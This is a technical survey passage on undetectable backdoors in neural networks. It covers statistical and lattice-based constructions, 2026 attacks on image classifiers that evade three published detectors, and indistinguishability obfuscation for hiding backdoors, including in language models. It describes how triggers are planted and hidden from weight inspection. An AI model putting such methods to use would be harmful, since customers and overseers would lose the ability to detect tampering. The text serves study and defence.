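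The hiding is statistical and needs no unproved assumption, but the backdoor's strength does need one, because an outsider with unlimited time could find z by trying every pattern. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa rely on earlier proofs that an efficient way to find a comparable pattern would also solve hard lattice problems.

They also tested four search methods on small tables. They ran three of them on tables with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, where the planted pattern gave results of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shortest results these three methods found had lengths of 0.03 to 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. They tried the fourth method, the LLL algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on tables with up to 50 columns. It recovers the planted pattern if the trainer makes the pattern's products too small.

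These results are much better than the theorem predicts because the trainer forced the products closer to zero than honest tables allow. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover such tables. The researchers think the difference may still be too hard to compute, but they haven't proved it.

Their demonstration on a full network also falls outside the useful range of the theorem. The network processes small greyscale pictures of clothing. With n = 784 and m = 256, the formulas give a distance of 0.57 and a strength of about 0.02, again without constants. A simple classifier that used the network's outputs reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so networks that meet the three constraints can learn something useful. But no one has yet shown a useful network at a size where the guarantees are strong.

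### Backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers

Few modern image classifiers leave any layer random. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, therefore bring the randomness in themselves. They start from a finished classifier and change only its last layers, which turn a list of image features into a score for each label. Their attack, published in May, has three parts:

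1. Choose a secret sparse direction s among the features, and search for a faint pattern that shifts the features along s when someone adds it to a picture.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the weights of selected units, together with a random multiple of s.
3. In the final layer, give the largest positive multiple to the label that the attacker wants.

When the pattern is present, the features move along s and the score for the chosen label rises most. The noise keeps the changes to the weights from being exact multiples of s, so they look like samples from a Gaussian distribution with extra variance in one sparse direction. Detecting that extra variance is the Sparse PCA problem.

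The researchers tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). These are averages over ten runs:

| Data | Network | Trigger success | Loss of ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 99.5% | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 99.6% | 0.2 |
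| House numbers | Small convolutional | 75.5% | 5.9 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 9.1 |
| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 95.5% | 1.4 |
| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 75.0% | 7.9 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 7.0 |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 70.8% | 0.4 |

The paper's summary reports a backdoor success rate above 93% on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points. In the full results, the success rate is as low as 61% on traffic signs, and the accuracy loss ranges from 0.2 to 9.1 points.

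Three published detectors did poorly, with an average advantage of 0.12 (the share of backdoored models flagged minus the share of clean models flagged). FeatureRE was useless because it flagged nearly all models of some kinds and none of the others. UNICORN flagged 28 of 90 backdoored models and 15 of 90 clean ones, a difference that is probably not due to chance.

### A proof about a different comparison

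The 2022 proofs compare a backdoored network with an honestly trained one. Nobody knows the probability distribution of honestly trained weights, so Choudhary and colleagues' proof instead compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has received the same noise but no secret direction.

They justify this by defining a clean model by its behaviour. Under mild conditions, the noise is too weak to change the model's answers, and in their tests the noisy copy agreed with the original on 97% to 99.97% of images. They argue that a model that behaves like a clean one is clean, so a sound detector must accept the noisy copy. If the detector can't distinguish the noisy copy from the backdoored model, it must accept the backdoored model too.

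This rules out detectors that are right about every model, including models that honest suppliers never release. A customer has an easier task, because they could reject any model whose last layer contains unexplained noise. This rule would also reject harmless noisy copies, but that would hardly matter. The theorem doesn't show that such noise is hard to find. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* similarly objects that the reference is no longer a naturally occurring set of weights.

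The tested models also lie far outside the theorem's range. For ResNet-18, with 512 features, k = 22 and ten altered units, θ should be much smaller than k√(log d / t), which is about 17. The smallest θ that Choudhary and colleagues report is about 9,200. They reply that θ doesn't grow faster than k as networks get wider, so the condition holds in the limit. But the logarithm grows so slowly that, at this ratio of θ to k, the condition would hold only in a layer whose width has more than 760,000 digits.

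When θ is 9,200, the secret direction accounts for about 95% of the squared size of the average change to a unit's weights. Anyone with the original weights could subtract them from the altered ones and see that the changes nearly all lie along one line, yet the theorem is supposed to hold even against an inspector who has the originals.

Someone who knows roughly what accuracy to expect could often tell the backdoored network from the noisy copy by running test images, without inspecting the weights. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copy of ResNet-18 classifies 86.8% of images correctly, and the backdoored version 78.3% on average. So the experiments support a different claim from the proof. The proof covers very weak signals in very wide layers, while the experiments show that three existing detectors miss strong signals.

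The paper doesn't measure backdoor strength either. The trigger may change each pixel by up to 24 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the taboo trap experiments, a one-step attack that changed pixels by about 5 on this scale made a CIFAR-10 network fail more than 90% of the time. An outsider with the weights might therefore do as well without the trigger on any single image, but would have to compute a new change for each one.

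### Directions that training creates by itself

Marte Eggen and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology take another approach in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, also from May 2026. A network that can tell deer from horses must contain a direction in its activations that leads from one to the other. The researchers find this direction with a simple linear classifier, keep its largest entries, and stretch one layer's weights along it. They then search for a faint pattern that pushes images of deer in that direction.

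The experiments used CIFAR-10 and medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue, with ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. The trigger caused the models to classify source-class images as the target class in 85% to 100% of cases. The Vision Transformers lost at most three points of accuracy on images without the trigger, while ResNet-18 lost up to nine. Neural Cleanse didn't identify the backdoor in any of the 16 settings.

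But the same triggers often worked on clean models, which shows how much the altered weights contributed:

| Network and change of label | Success on the clean model | Success on the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, one blood cell type to another (basophil to eosinophil) | 0% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| ResNet-18, deer to horse | 64% | 90% |
| Vision Transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% |

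In the last case the planted backdoor added almost nothing to an ordinary adversarial example.

The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that nobody can reliably detect the change. The 2022 proofs need a random secret direction, whereas here the direction comes from the classes themselves. The researchers accept that an inspector could estimate it and might know how far the attacker stretched the weights. They still expect detection to fail, because trained networks already have many strong directions and a planted one looks like a learned one. This is plausible for a customer who has no clean model for comparison. But the direction is hardly a secret, since anyone with the weights and some images of both classes can look for it.

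### The constructions compared

| Construction | Suitable networks | What the key holder can do | Evidence that it is hidden | Advantage over an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine features, Goldwasser and colleagues | One random cosine layer | Flip any answer | Proof, if lattice problems are hard | None: strength below 1 |
| ReLU features, Goldwasser and colleagues | One random ReLU layer and a trained threshold | Push the total over the threshold | Proof, if Sparse PCA is hard | Unknown |
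| Frozen first layer, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa | Deep networks that meet three constraints | Change the input while the output stays almost the same | Proof without assumptions, up to a distance of about √(m/n) | About 2^(n/m) before corrections, if lattice problems are hard |
| Noise and a sparse direction, Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Obtain one chosen label | Proof against a noisy copy, if Sparse PCA is hard; the tested models lie outside its range | Not measured |
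| Learned directions, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | Trained image classifiers | Move one class to another | Conjecture and tests | Not measured; some triggers also fool clean models |

None of the five is non-replicable, since the trigger is a fixed change to the input.

### How secure the assumptions are

If the lattice assumption failed, the consequences would differ for the two backdoors that use it. A fast algorithm for CLWE would let inspectors recognise backdoored cosine networks. The frozen-layer backdoor would stay just as well hidden, but outsiders might be able to find collisions as good as the trainer's.

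Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out that cryptographers examined the lattice assumptions extensively while choosing standards meant to resist quantum computers. NIST published two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in August 2024. Both rely on structured lattices, so an attack on them would not necessarily affect the backdoors.

Structured lattices follow a repeating algebraic pattern, which keeps cryptographic keys short. Plain LWE and CLWE get their hardness from arbitrary lattices, which need not have this pattern. An algorithm for arbitrary lattices would also work on structured ones, but an attack that depended on the pattern would not solve plain LWE or CLWE, so the backdoor proofs would still stand. A quantum attack of this kind would also need a large quantum computer, whereas the proofs are about inspectors with ordinary computers.

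A faster algorithm for arbitrary lattices would matter more. A quasi-polynomial algorithm, for example, would take a number of steps that grows roughly like n^(log n), which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than 2ⁿ. The assumption behind most of these results would still formally hold, since it only rules out polynomial-time algorithms. But the algorithm would contradict the stronger assumption behind the frozen-layer backdoor with m = 1, that lattice problems take nearly exponential time.

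Sparse PCA depends on the planted clique conjecture, so progress on lattice problems wouldn't directly affect it. But researchers already know algorithms for it that are faster than exhaustive search, and the conjecture doesn't specify how quickly an inspector's advantage must shrink. Nobody can therefore quantify the guarantee for a layer of 512 features, even when θ is small enough for the theorem to apply.

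## What it would mean to obfuscate a neural network

The strongest proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who reads the weights apply only to networks with a layer of random numbers that training doesn't change. Program obfuscation, which makes a program's code reveal as little as possible, could in theory hide a backdoor in any network. The most natural definition of "as little as possible" turned out to be unachievable, so cryptographers had to work out a different one.

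### The virtual black box

Ideally, someone who holds the obfuscated code would learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running the program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, call such a program a virtual black box. Their main definition covers circuits, which are programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates that act on bits. An obfuscator O has to meet three conditions for every circuit C:

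1. O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
2. O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C.
3. For every fast algorithm A that reads O(C) and outputs one bit, there is a fast algorithm S that can only query C, and that outputs 1 almost equally often:

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ α(|C|)

The superscript means that S can query C. S also receives the size of the circuit, |C|. The function α is negligible.

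The single bit can be the answer to any yes-or-no question about the program, such as whether it contains a signature checker. If the program were a virtual black box, reading the code wouldn't help anyone answer it. Any backdoor that can't be detected by querying the model then couldn't be detected by inspecting it either, as long as honest suppliers also obfuscated their models and made them the same size.

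### Programs that run on their own code

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof starts with two small programs that share two secret strings, α and β:

- C(x) outputs β if x = α, and a string of zeros otherwise.
- D(P) takes another program P as its input. It outputs 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose α is 4821 and β is 7306. Someone who can only send queries will try numbers in C and keep getting 0000. They can also write programs and submit them to D, but D outputs 0 unless a program happens to return 7306 when given 4821. With 128-bit strings instead of four digits, they would in practice never succeed, and they couldn't tell C from a program Z that always outputs zeros.

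Someone who has the code of both programs can run D with C as its input. D then outputs 1, whereas with Z as its input it almost always outputs 0. The code therefore reveals a bit that queries don't, even after scrambling, because the scrambled D still runs whatever program it receives and the scrambled C still returns β when given α.

Barak and colleagues get the same result with one program by combining C and D into F, where F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x). Anyone who has the code of F can split it into code for C and code for D, then run D on the code for C. Someone with only black-box access to F can't do this because they have no code to give D as input.

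Circuits need an extra step, because a circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length and the obfuscated C may be too long for D. The modified D outputs an encryption of α and can apply single gates to encrypted bits. Someone who has C's code can use D to run C on the encrypted α one gate at a time, without seeing α. If the result is an encryption of β, D outputs α.

Barak and colleagues also constructed programs whose original source code anyone can reconstruct from any equivalent version, in time roughly proportional to the square of the program's running time, while queries alone don't reveal even one particular bit. Even an obfuscator that had unlimited computing time, or one that was allowed to make occasional mistakes, couldn't protect these programs.

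If factoring large numbers is hard, such programs exist even among threshold circuits of constant depth. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, so these circuits are in effect neural networks with a fixed number of layers, whose units are either on or off. Under that assumption, no method can turn every neural network, or even every shallow one, into a virtual black box.

The proof doesn't rule out obfuscating a particular useful function. For example, cryptographers can obfuscate a program that checks a password p by having it store a scrambled value R(p) and compare that with R(x) for each attempt x. If R behaves like a random function, the stored value only helps an attacker test guesses. Functions that anyone can learn completely from queries are also easy to obfuscate, because the owner can publish the program a learner would reconstruct. The proof doesn't settle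 whether a given image classifier can be a virtual black box.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It keeps the first two conditions and replaces the third. For any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function, every fast algorithm A must satisfy

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k).

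Here are two circuits with five gates each. Both output 1 if exactly one of their two inputs is 1:

- C₁ = (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y)
- C₂ = (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y)

| x | y | x AND NOT y | NOT x AND y | C₁ | x OR y | NOT x OR NOT y | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

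The two circuits compute the same function in different ways. After obfuscation, an inspector can still see that the circuit computes that function, but can't tell which of the two the programmer wrote.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is easy given unlimited time. The obfuscator lists all circuits of the same size as its input in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. It therefore outputs the same circuit for any two equivalent inputs of the same size. But if the programmer's circuit happens to be the first equivalent one in the list, the obfuscator outputs it unchanged.

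The definition also gives no direct guarantee about circuits that compute different functions. A backdoored network computes a different function from a clean one, so iO doesn't seem suited to hiding a backdoor.

### Why so weak a guarantee is useful

An efficient iO obfuscator hides at least as much as any other obfuscator could. Suppose another obfuscator O′ hides some fact about a circuit C. Someone with an iO obfuscator O can hide the same fact, without knowing how O′ works, by adding idle gates to C until it is as large as O′(C) and then applying O.

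The padded C and O′(C) have the same size and compute the same function, so no fast test can distinguish O(padded C) from O(O′(C)). O(O′(C)) can't reveal anything that O′(C) hides, because anyone with O′(C) could apply O to it. So O(padded C) also hides whatever O′(C) hides.

Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) formalized this idea in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*. An obfuscator O is best-possible if a fast algorithm can extract nothing from O(C₁) that a fast algorithm couldn't also extract from any other circuit C₂ of the same size that computes the same function. They proved that this definition is equivalent to iO for efficient obfuscators.

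Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is the "best possible" obfuscation, but it can still protect a program poorly. If every program that computes a function reveals a secret, the obfuscated program reveals it too. For example, the source code of some programs can be reconstructed by anyone who has any equivalent version, so iO cannot hide it.

Goldwasser and Rothblum also showed that efficient iO can't be statistically secure, even for very simple formulas, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The hierarchy is a sequence of ever harder classes of problems, and most researchers believe it doesn't collapse. The security of iO therefore has to depend on limits to the inspector's computing power.

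The same property makes iO good at erasing marks. An owner might label a program by writing a message into its code without changing its behaviour. Barak and colleagues showed that a thief with an efficient iO obfuscator could remove any such label, because after obfuscation the marked program is indistinguishable from an unmarked one padded to the same size. Backdoors and watermarks based on secret wrong answers would survive, because they are part of the program's behaviour.

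### A construction in 2021 and its cost in 2026

Researchers proposed the first candidate for efficient iO in 2013. Early candidates relied on new assumptions, and several of these turned out to be false. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai announced a construction in 2020, and published it in 2021, that uses four assumptions cryptographers had already studied in other settings:

- Learning With Errors, the lattice problem from the previous section, is hard.
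- A related problem is hard in which most equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- There is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
- A standard problem about elliptic curves is hard.

All four assumptions have to hold against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve assumption. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Schneier on Security, 2020), Bruce Schneier called the achievement amazing in theory and its assumptions realistic, though he found the proofs "kind of ugly".

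The construction uses functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder compute one function of an encrypted message and learn nothing else about the message. An obfuscator can encrypt the circuit and give out a key for running it. But the user also has to choose the input, and the usual method takes this in one bit at a time, creating a new encryption inside the encrypted computation for each bit.

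In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace these nested encryptions with matrix multiplications. In their June 2026 revision, they estimate that this makes that part of the work at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. The functional encryption still takes almost all the running time, and they describe iO as "far from practical". Their scheme also depends on a new lattice assumption, which cryptographers have had little time to attack.

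The size of the obfuscated program was once an obstacle in itself. According to a survey of constructions in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), one early line of work turned a formula of size s into a program of size about s^10.92, later reduced to s⁵. For a formula with 1,000 gates, ignoring constants, that reduces the program's size from about 10³³ to 10¹⁵. A later method produces a program twice the size of the original circuit, plus a polynomial in the security parameter, circuit depth and input length. This is efficient in theory for very large circuits, but the polynomial can be enormous in practice.

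Machina iO, a team in the Ethereum Foundation's PSE group, is trying to turn iO into working software. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* describes this work as very early and truly practical iO as a long way off.

The team's roadmap for 2026, PSE's *Machina iO*, targets at least 64 input bits, which it calls the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". For very short inputs, a lookup table works better. A 4-bit input has only 16 possible values, so the owner could publish all 16 answers, and that table would be a perfect virtual black box. A table for 64-bit inputs would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ entries. Even the small digit reader LeNet5 takes 6,272 bits of input. At roughly 500 gates for each 8-bit multiply-and-add, its circuit would have about half a billion gates.

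### What no obfuscator can hide

An obfuscated program must still produce the same outputs as the original, so obfuscation can't hide anything that those outputs reveal. Suppose a model outputs a weighted sum of 784 pixels plus a constant. A blank image gives the constant, say 0.3. An image with only the first pixel set to 1 gives 0.8, so the first weight is 0.5. After 785 queries like these, the user knows every weight, even if the program is obfuscated.

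Deep networks are harder to reconstruct exactly, but a thief can still train a copy on a network's outputs. Attackers can also use the outputs to learn about the training data. In a membership inference attack, they work out whether a particular person's record was in the data, for example from the model's unusually high confidence on that record. In a model inversion attack, they search for inputs that resemble the training examples.

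Putting an obfuscated model on a customer's computer can make such attacks easier. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones. It loses this control once the customer has a copy.

### An honest firm that obfuscates its models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues at Yale, uses iO to hide a backdoor in a network trained by any method. It assumes that honest firms obfuscate their models too, to protect trade secrets and private training data. An honest firm follows four steps:

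1. Train a network f in the usual way. Its inputs and output are numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Turn f into a Boolean circuit by rounding each input to k binary digits and calculating with bits.
3. Obfuscate the circuit with iO.
4. Turn the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network.

The rounding in step 2 changes the output by at most L/2ᵏ, where L limits how steeply f can change. If L is 100 and k is 16, the error is at most about 0.0015.

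Step 4 is possible because network units can imitate logic gates, as they do in the checksum backdoor. Reading the binary digits of an input is the difficult part. A digit jumps from 0 to 1 at certain values, but the output of a ReLU network can't jump, so it will be wrong close to those values. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this by running the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input, where n is the number of inputs, and taking the median answer. The median is right because most of the copies are far enough from a jump. For a network with 784 inputs, the resulting network contains 1,569 copies of the obfuscated circuit.

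### The dishonest firm's extra step

A dishonest firm adds a backdoor between steps 2 and 3. The backdoor has two locks, which the firm opens with numbers in the low-order digits of the input.

The first lock uses a pseudorandom generator, PRG, which stretches a secret seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no fast test can tell from random ones. The firm picks a seed s*, computes r = PRG(s*), and stores only r in the circuit. The second lock is a signature checker like the one described earlier. If u and σ are the two numbers in the low-order digits, the circuit outputs a value c of the firm's choice when

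PRG(u) = r and σ is a valid signature of the high-order digits.

Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

A signature checker alone wouldn't work with iO. Valid signatures always exist, so a circuit with a checker never computes quite the same function as an honest one. The generator provides a way round this, through an intermediate circuit that nobody needs to build:

| Circuit before obfuscation | Stored value r | Can the backdoor open? |
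|---|---|---|
| Honest | None | There is no backdoor |
| Intermediate | 2λ random bits | Almost certainly never |
| Backdoored | PRG(s*) | Yes, with s* and a valid signature |

There are 2^(2λ) possible values of r but only 2^λ seeds. With 3-bit seeds, at most 8 of the 64 possible values come from a seed, so a random r has at most a 1 in 8 chance of being one of them. With 128-bit seeds, that chance is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The intermediate circuit therefore almost certainly computes the same function as the honest one, and iO makes the two indistinguishable.

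The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ only in whether r is random or comes from the generator. An inspector who could tell them apart after obfuscation could also tell the generator's output from random bits, which no fast test can do. The step from the honest circuit to the intermediate one is also undetectable, so no fast inspector can tell the honest circuit from the backdoored one. Turning both circuits back into networks doesn't help the inspector, because anyone could do that conversion.

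### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and that an efficient, secure iO obfuscator exists for all circuits of polynomial size. Under these assumptions, for any trained network with a limit L on its steepness and any ε above 0, a dishonest firm can plant a backdoor in polynomial time such that:

- nobody can efficiently distinguish the backdoored network from the honest obfuscated one, even with white-box access;
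- the backdoor is non-replicable;
- the key holder can bring the output within ε of c by changing each input number by at most ε.

The 2022 constructions had either white-box undetectability or non-replicability, but not both. In the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, non-replicability also comes from the signature. A triggered input reveals the seed, which is the same every time, but each new input needs its own signature. They state that obfuscation is essential for non-replicability because an inspector could otherwise read the signing key in the network, but the circuit in their formula contains only the public key.

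Unlike the backdoor in cosine networks, this one also gives its owner an advantage over outsiders. If L is 100, an outsider has to change some input by at least 0.005 to move the honest network's output by 0.5. The key holder can move the backdoored network's output that far with changes of a millionth.

The published proof has a gap at these triggered inputs. It assumes that the backdoored circuit's output barely changes when the input changes slightly, but changing one digit of a valid signature turns the backdoor off. The result still seems to hold if the attacker uses inputs with exactly k binary digits, because nearly all the shifted copies then have the same digits as the original, so the median is correct.

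The construction also needs very precise inputs. In the proof, each input number has enough extra digits to hold the whole seed and signature, or 640 bits for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. An attacker could spread these bits over many inputs, but a standard 8-bit pixel has little room for them.

### How much the theorem proves

Both networks in the theorem are obfuscated. No supplier sells such networks today, so a customer who received one could reject it without looking for a backdoor. Step 4 alone makes the circuit for a small digit reader more than a thousand times larger, and iO adds further overhead. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and leave open whether weaker or heuristic obfuscation would be enough.

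Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides the difference between two circuits only if they are the same size, and the backdoor adds gates. The honest firm must therefore pad its circuit with idle gates to match, or an inspector could detect the backdoor by counting gates. The published steps leave out this padding, and an honest firm has no reason of its own to add it.

The reason Kalavasis and colleagues give for obfuscating is also weaker than it looks. They argue that customers would have roughly black-box access to an obfuscated model, so a company could distribute it without revealing how it works. That is what a virtual black box would provide. iO guarantees only that the obfuscated model reveals no more than any equivalent program of similar size would.

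These objections would carry less weight if iO became efficient enough for practical use. Companies might then obfuscate their models routinely, and a customer who insisted on readable weights would have fewer suppliers to choose from. The theorem is best read as a warning that once honest models are obfuscated, reading the weights no longer protects the customer. It also applies to language models, where triggers can be hidden in the wording of a prompt. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) also uses iO to prove that no efficient method can recognise incoming triggers for every circuit.

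### What engineers call obfuscation

Software companies already obfuscate their products in a looser sense. Kalavasis and colleagues cite Microsoft, which distributes Office as machine code and keeps the source code private. They consider this as good as black-box access, but people do analyse machine code. Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that many obfuscation techniques in everyday use have no provable security.

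A company that ships a neural network inside a phone app can remove the names of the network's layers, split or merge the layers, and store the result in a custom file format. This stops people from opening the file with standard tools, but they can still run the app in a debugger and record the calculations, since the phone has to carry them out.

The company can also shuffle the units within each layer, along with the weights that connect them. Like the alphabetical obfuscator on a small scale, this hides only the order the trainer used. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, but nobody needs to find the original one, because the shuffled network gives the same answers, has the same gradients with respect to its input, and is just as easy to train further. An inspector can also sort the units, for instance by the size of their largest weight, which will usually make two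 shuffled copies of the same network identical.

Secure hardware gives stronger protection. The company encrypts the weights, and only a protected chip in the customer's device can decrypt them, run the model and release the answers. If nobody can extract the key or the weights from the chip, the customer has only black-box access. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the customer never holds code that they can read and run. Cryptographers have also proposed obfuscation schemes that need far less computation than iO in software because a small tamper-proof chip stores just a key.

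| Method | What it can hide | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or restructured files | The layout of the model, from people with standard tools | The analyst's lack of time or skill |
| Shuffled units | The original order of the units | Nothing, but the order has little value |
| Secure hardware | Everything except the answers | The chip and its manufacturer |
| iO | As much as any program of similar size could | Unproved assumptions about hard problems |

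Attackers have extracted secrets from protected chips by measuring their timing or power use, so the security of such hardware depends on the particular device rather than on a mathematical proof. Secure hardware may still be all the obfuscation a dishonest trainer needs, because the customer couldn't see the weights and the signature backdoor would stay hidden.

### Weights that nobody understands

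Ordinary neural networks are hard to understand even when nobody has tried to hide anything in them. The same is true of other software, and Barak and colleagues joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". But an inspector's failure to understand an ordinary network doesn't show that its secrets are safe, because a new method of inspection could expose them. A proof based on iO rules this out for every fast method, including those that nobody has invented yet, as long as its assumptions hold.

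An inspector who has a network's unobfuscated weights may not need to understand it. They can compute exact gradients, compare the network with an earlier version, or remove units one at a time and see what changes.

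## Does obfuscation make a model harder to attack?

If obfuscation can keep an inspector from using a network's weights, it might keep an attacker from using them too. Kalavasis and colleagues recommend it for protecting trade secrets and training data, but one could make a similar argument about adversarial examples:

1. Attackers who have a model's weights do better than attackers who can only send it queries.
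2. Strong obfuscation leaves someone who holds the model no better off than someone who can only send it queries.
3. Attackers who can only send queries fail.
4. So an obfuscated model resists attack.

Statements 2 and 3 are enough to reach the conclusion, and statement 1 explains why obfuscation would make a difference. For ordinary image classifiers, statement 1 is largely true, statement 2 holds for a virtual black box but not in general for iO, and statement 3 is false.

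### What the weights are worth

Anyone who has the weights can also run the model, so white-box access is at least as useful to an attacker as black-box access, and in practice it is usually more useful. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. Three use gradients. The fourth, Square, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, was the weakest.

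Much of the advantage of having the weights is speed. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. Someone with the weights can get the gradient for all of them with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. Someone without the weights can estimate it by changing each number slightly and measuring how the score changes, which takes 3,073 runs. An attack of 50 steps then needs about 154,000 runs, roughly a thousand times as much work. Better estimation methods need far fewer.

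Given enough queries, an attacker who can only query a model can do nearly as well as one who can use its gradients, at least if the model is fragile. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier behind an image filter that gave almost no protection. When each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the gradient-based PGD attack and the query-based Square attack both reduced accuracy to zero. When the overall size of the change was limited instead, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.4% and Square to 12.9%.

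### What obfuscation would take away

A virtual black box would make statement 2 true almost by definition, since an attacker could learn nothing from its code that they couldn't learn from queries. (The basic definition covers only attackers who output a single bit, and an adversarial example is much longer, so this use would need a stronger version.) But Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can turn every network into a virtual black box.

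iO guarantees only the best possible obfuscation. An obfuscated classifier is about as hard to attack as the most resistant program of the same size that computes the same function, because anyone who holds that program could obfuscate it and run the same attack. The obfuscated classifier may still be no harder to attack than the original. It consists of logic gates, so standard attack software, which needs to compute a gradient, would fail on it. But an attacker can still run it on slightly different images and estimate the gradient from its answers, which no program that computes the same function can prevent.

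### Attacks that don't need the weights

An attacker can build an attack on a substitute network and transfer it to the target without querying the target. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

*RobustBlack* (2024) reports how often eleven black-box attacks, most of them transferred, fooled two versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Ten of them fooled the ordinary version between 44% and nearly 100% of the time. The other version had gone through adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The published success rates against it are between 1% and 4%.

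An attacker who can query the model has more options. If the model returns scores, each query shows whether a change helped. For instance, if brightening one pixel by 0.01 lowers the score for "cat" from 0.700 to 0.698, the gradient at that pixel is about −0.2. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that gets the wrong label and move it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

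The attacker can also train a copy on the model's answers, use the copy's gradients to make adversarial examples, and try them on the original. The copy doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its gradients point in roughly the right direction.

Obfuscation doesn't affect any of these attacks. In the *RobustBlack* tests, the attackers had no access to either version's weights, so the difference between the two versions came from training, not secrecy.

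Hiding the weights might matter more for a model that is already hard to attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that white-box attacks reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 47%. Black-box attacks did far less damage to the robust ResNet-50, though the comparison is rough because the networks and images differ. Obfuscation could prevent some of the extra damage, but probably less of it if the attacker can send unlimited queries.

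### A copy on the attacker's own machine

Someone who holds an obfuscated model can query it offline, with no rate limit and no log. Kalavasis and colleagues count this as an advantage for the company, which no longer has to pay for the computing power to answer customers' queries. It also helps attackers, and the company can't fix a copy it has already released.

| What an attacker can do | Published weights | Virtual black box on the attacker's machine | Hosted model |
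|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gradients directly | Yes | No | No |
| Retrain the network or reuse its parts | Yes | No | No |
| Transfer attacks from other networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send unlimited queries unobserved | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep a version that the owner has since fixed | Yes | Yes | No |

So ideal obfuscation would make a released model safer, but still not as safe as a hosted one. It would stop people from modifying the model, which may matter more to some companies than resistance to adversarial examples.

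An obfuscated program also can't reliably store information between runs. It could keep a count of suspicious queries in an encrypted file, but whoever holds the program can restore an earlier version of the file. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explored this problem in a 2021 thought experiment, *Secure homes for digital people*. In it, a person whose mind runs as software fears that someone will steal the code and run copies in horrible conditions. Christiano proposes putting the mind in a virtual home that it controls and applying iO to both together. Whoever holds the code could then run it only as a whole, and couldn't read the mind's thoughts or change its surroundings.

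The holder could still save a snapshot, try a billion messages on it, and rewind after each one until the mind responded as they wanted. Christiano notes that no program on an ordinary computer can prevent this. The remedy is a small tamper-resistant chip that keeps a secret key and a counter. For each new message, the chip signs it together with the counter's value, then raises the counter by one. The obfuscated program rejects any message without a valid signature for the current step, so the holder can't rewind and try another. A trusted party could do the same over a network.

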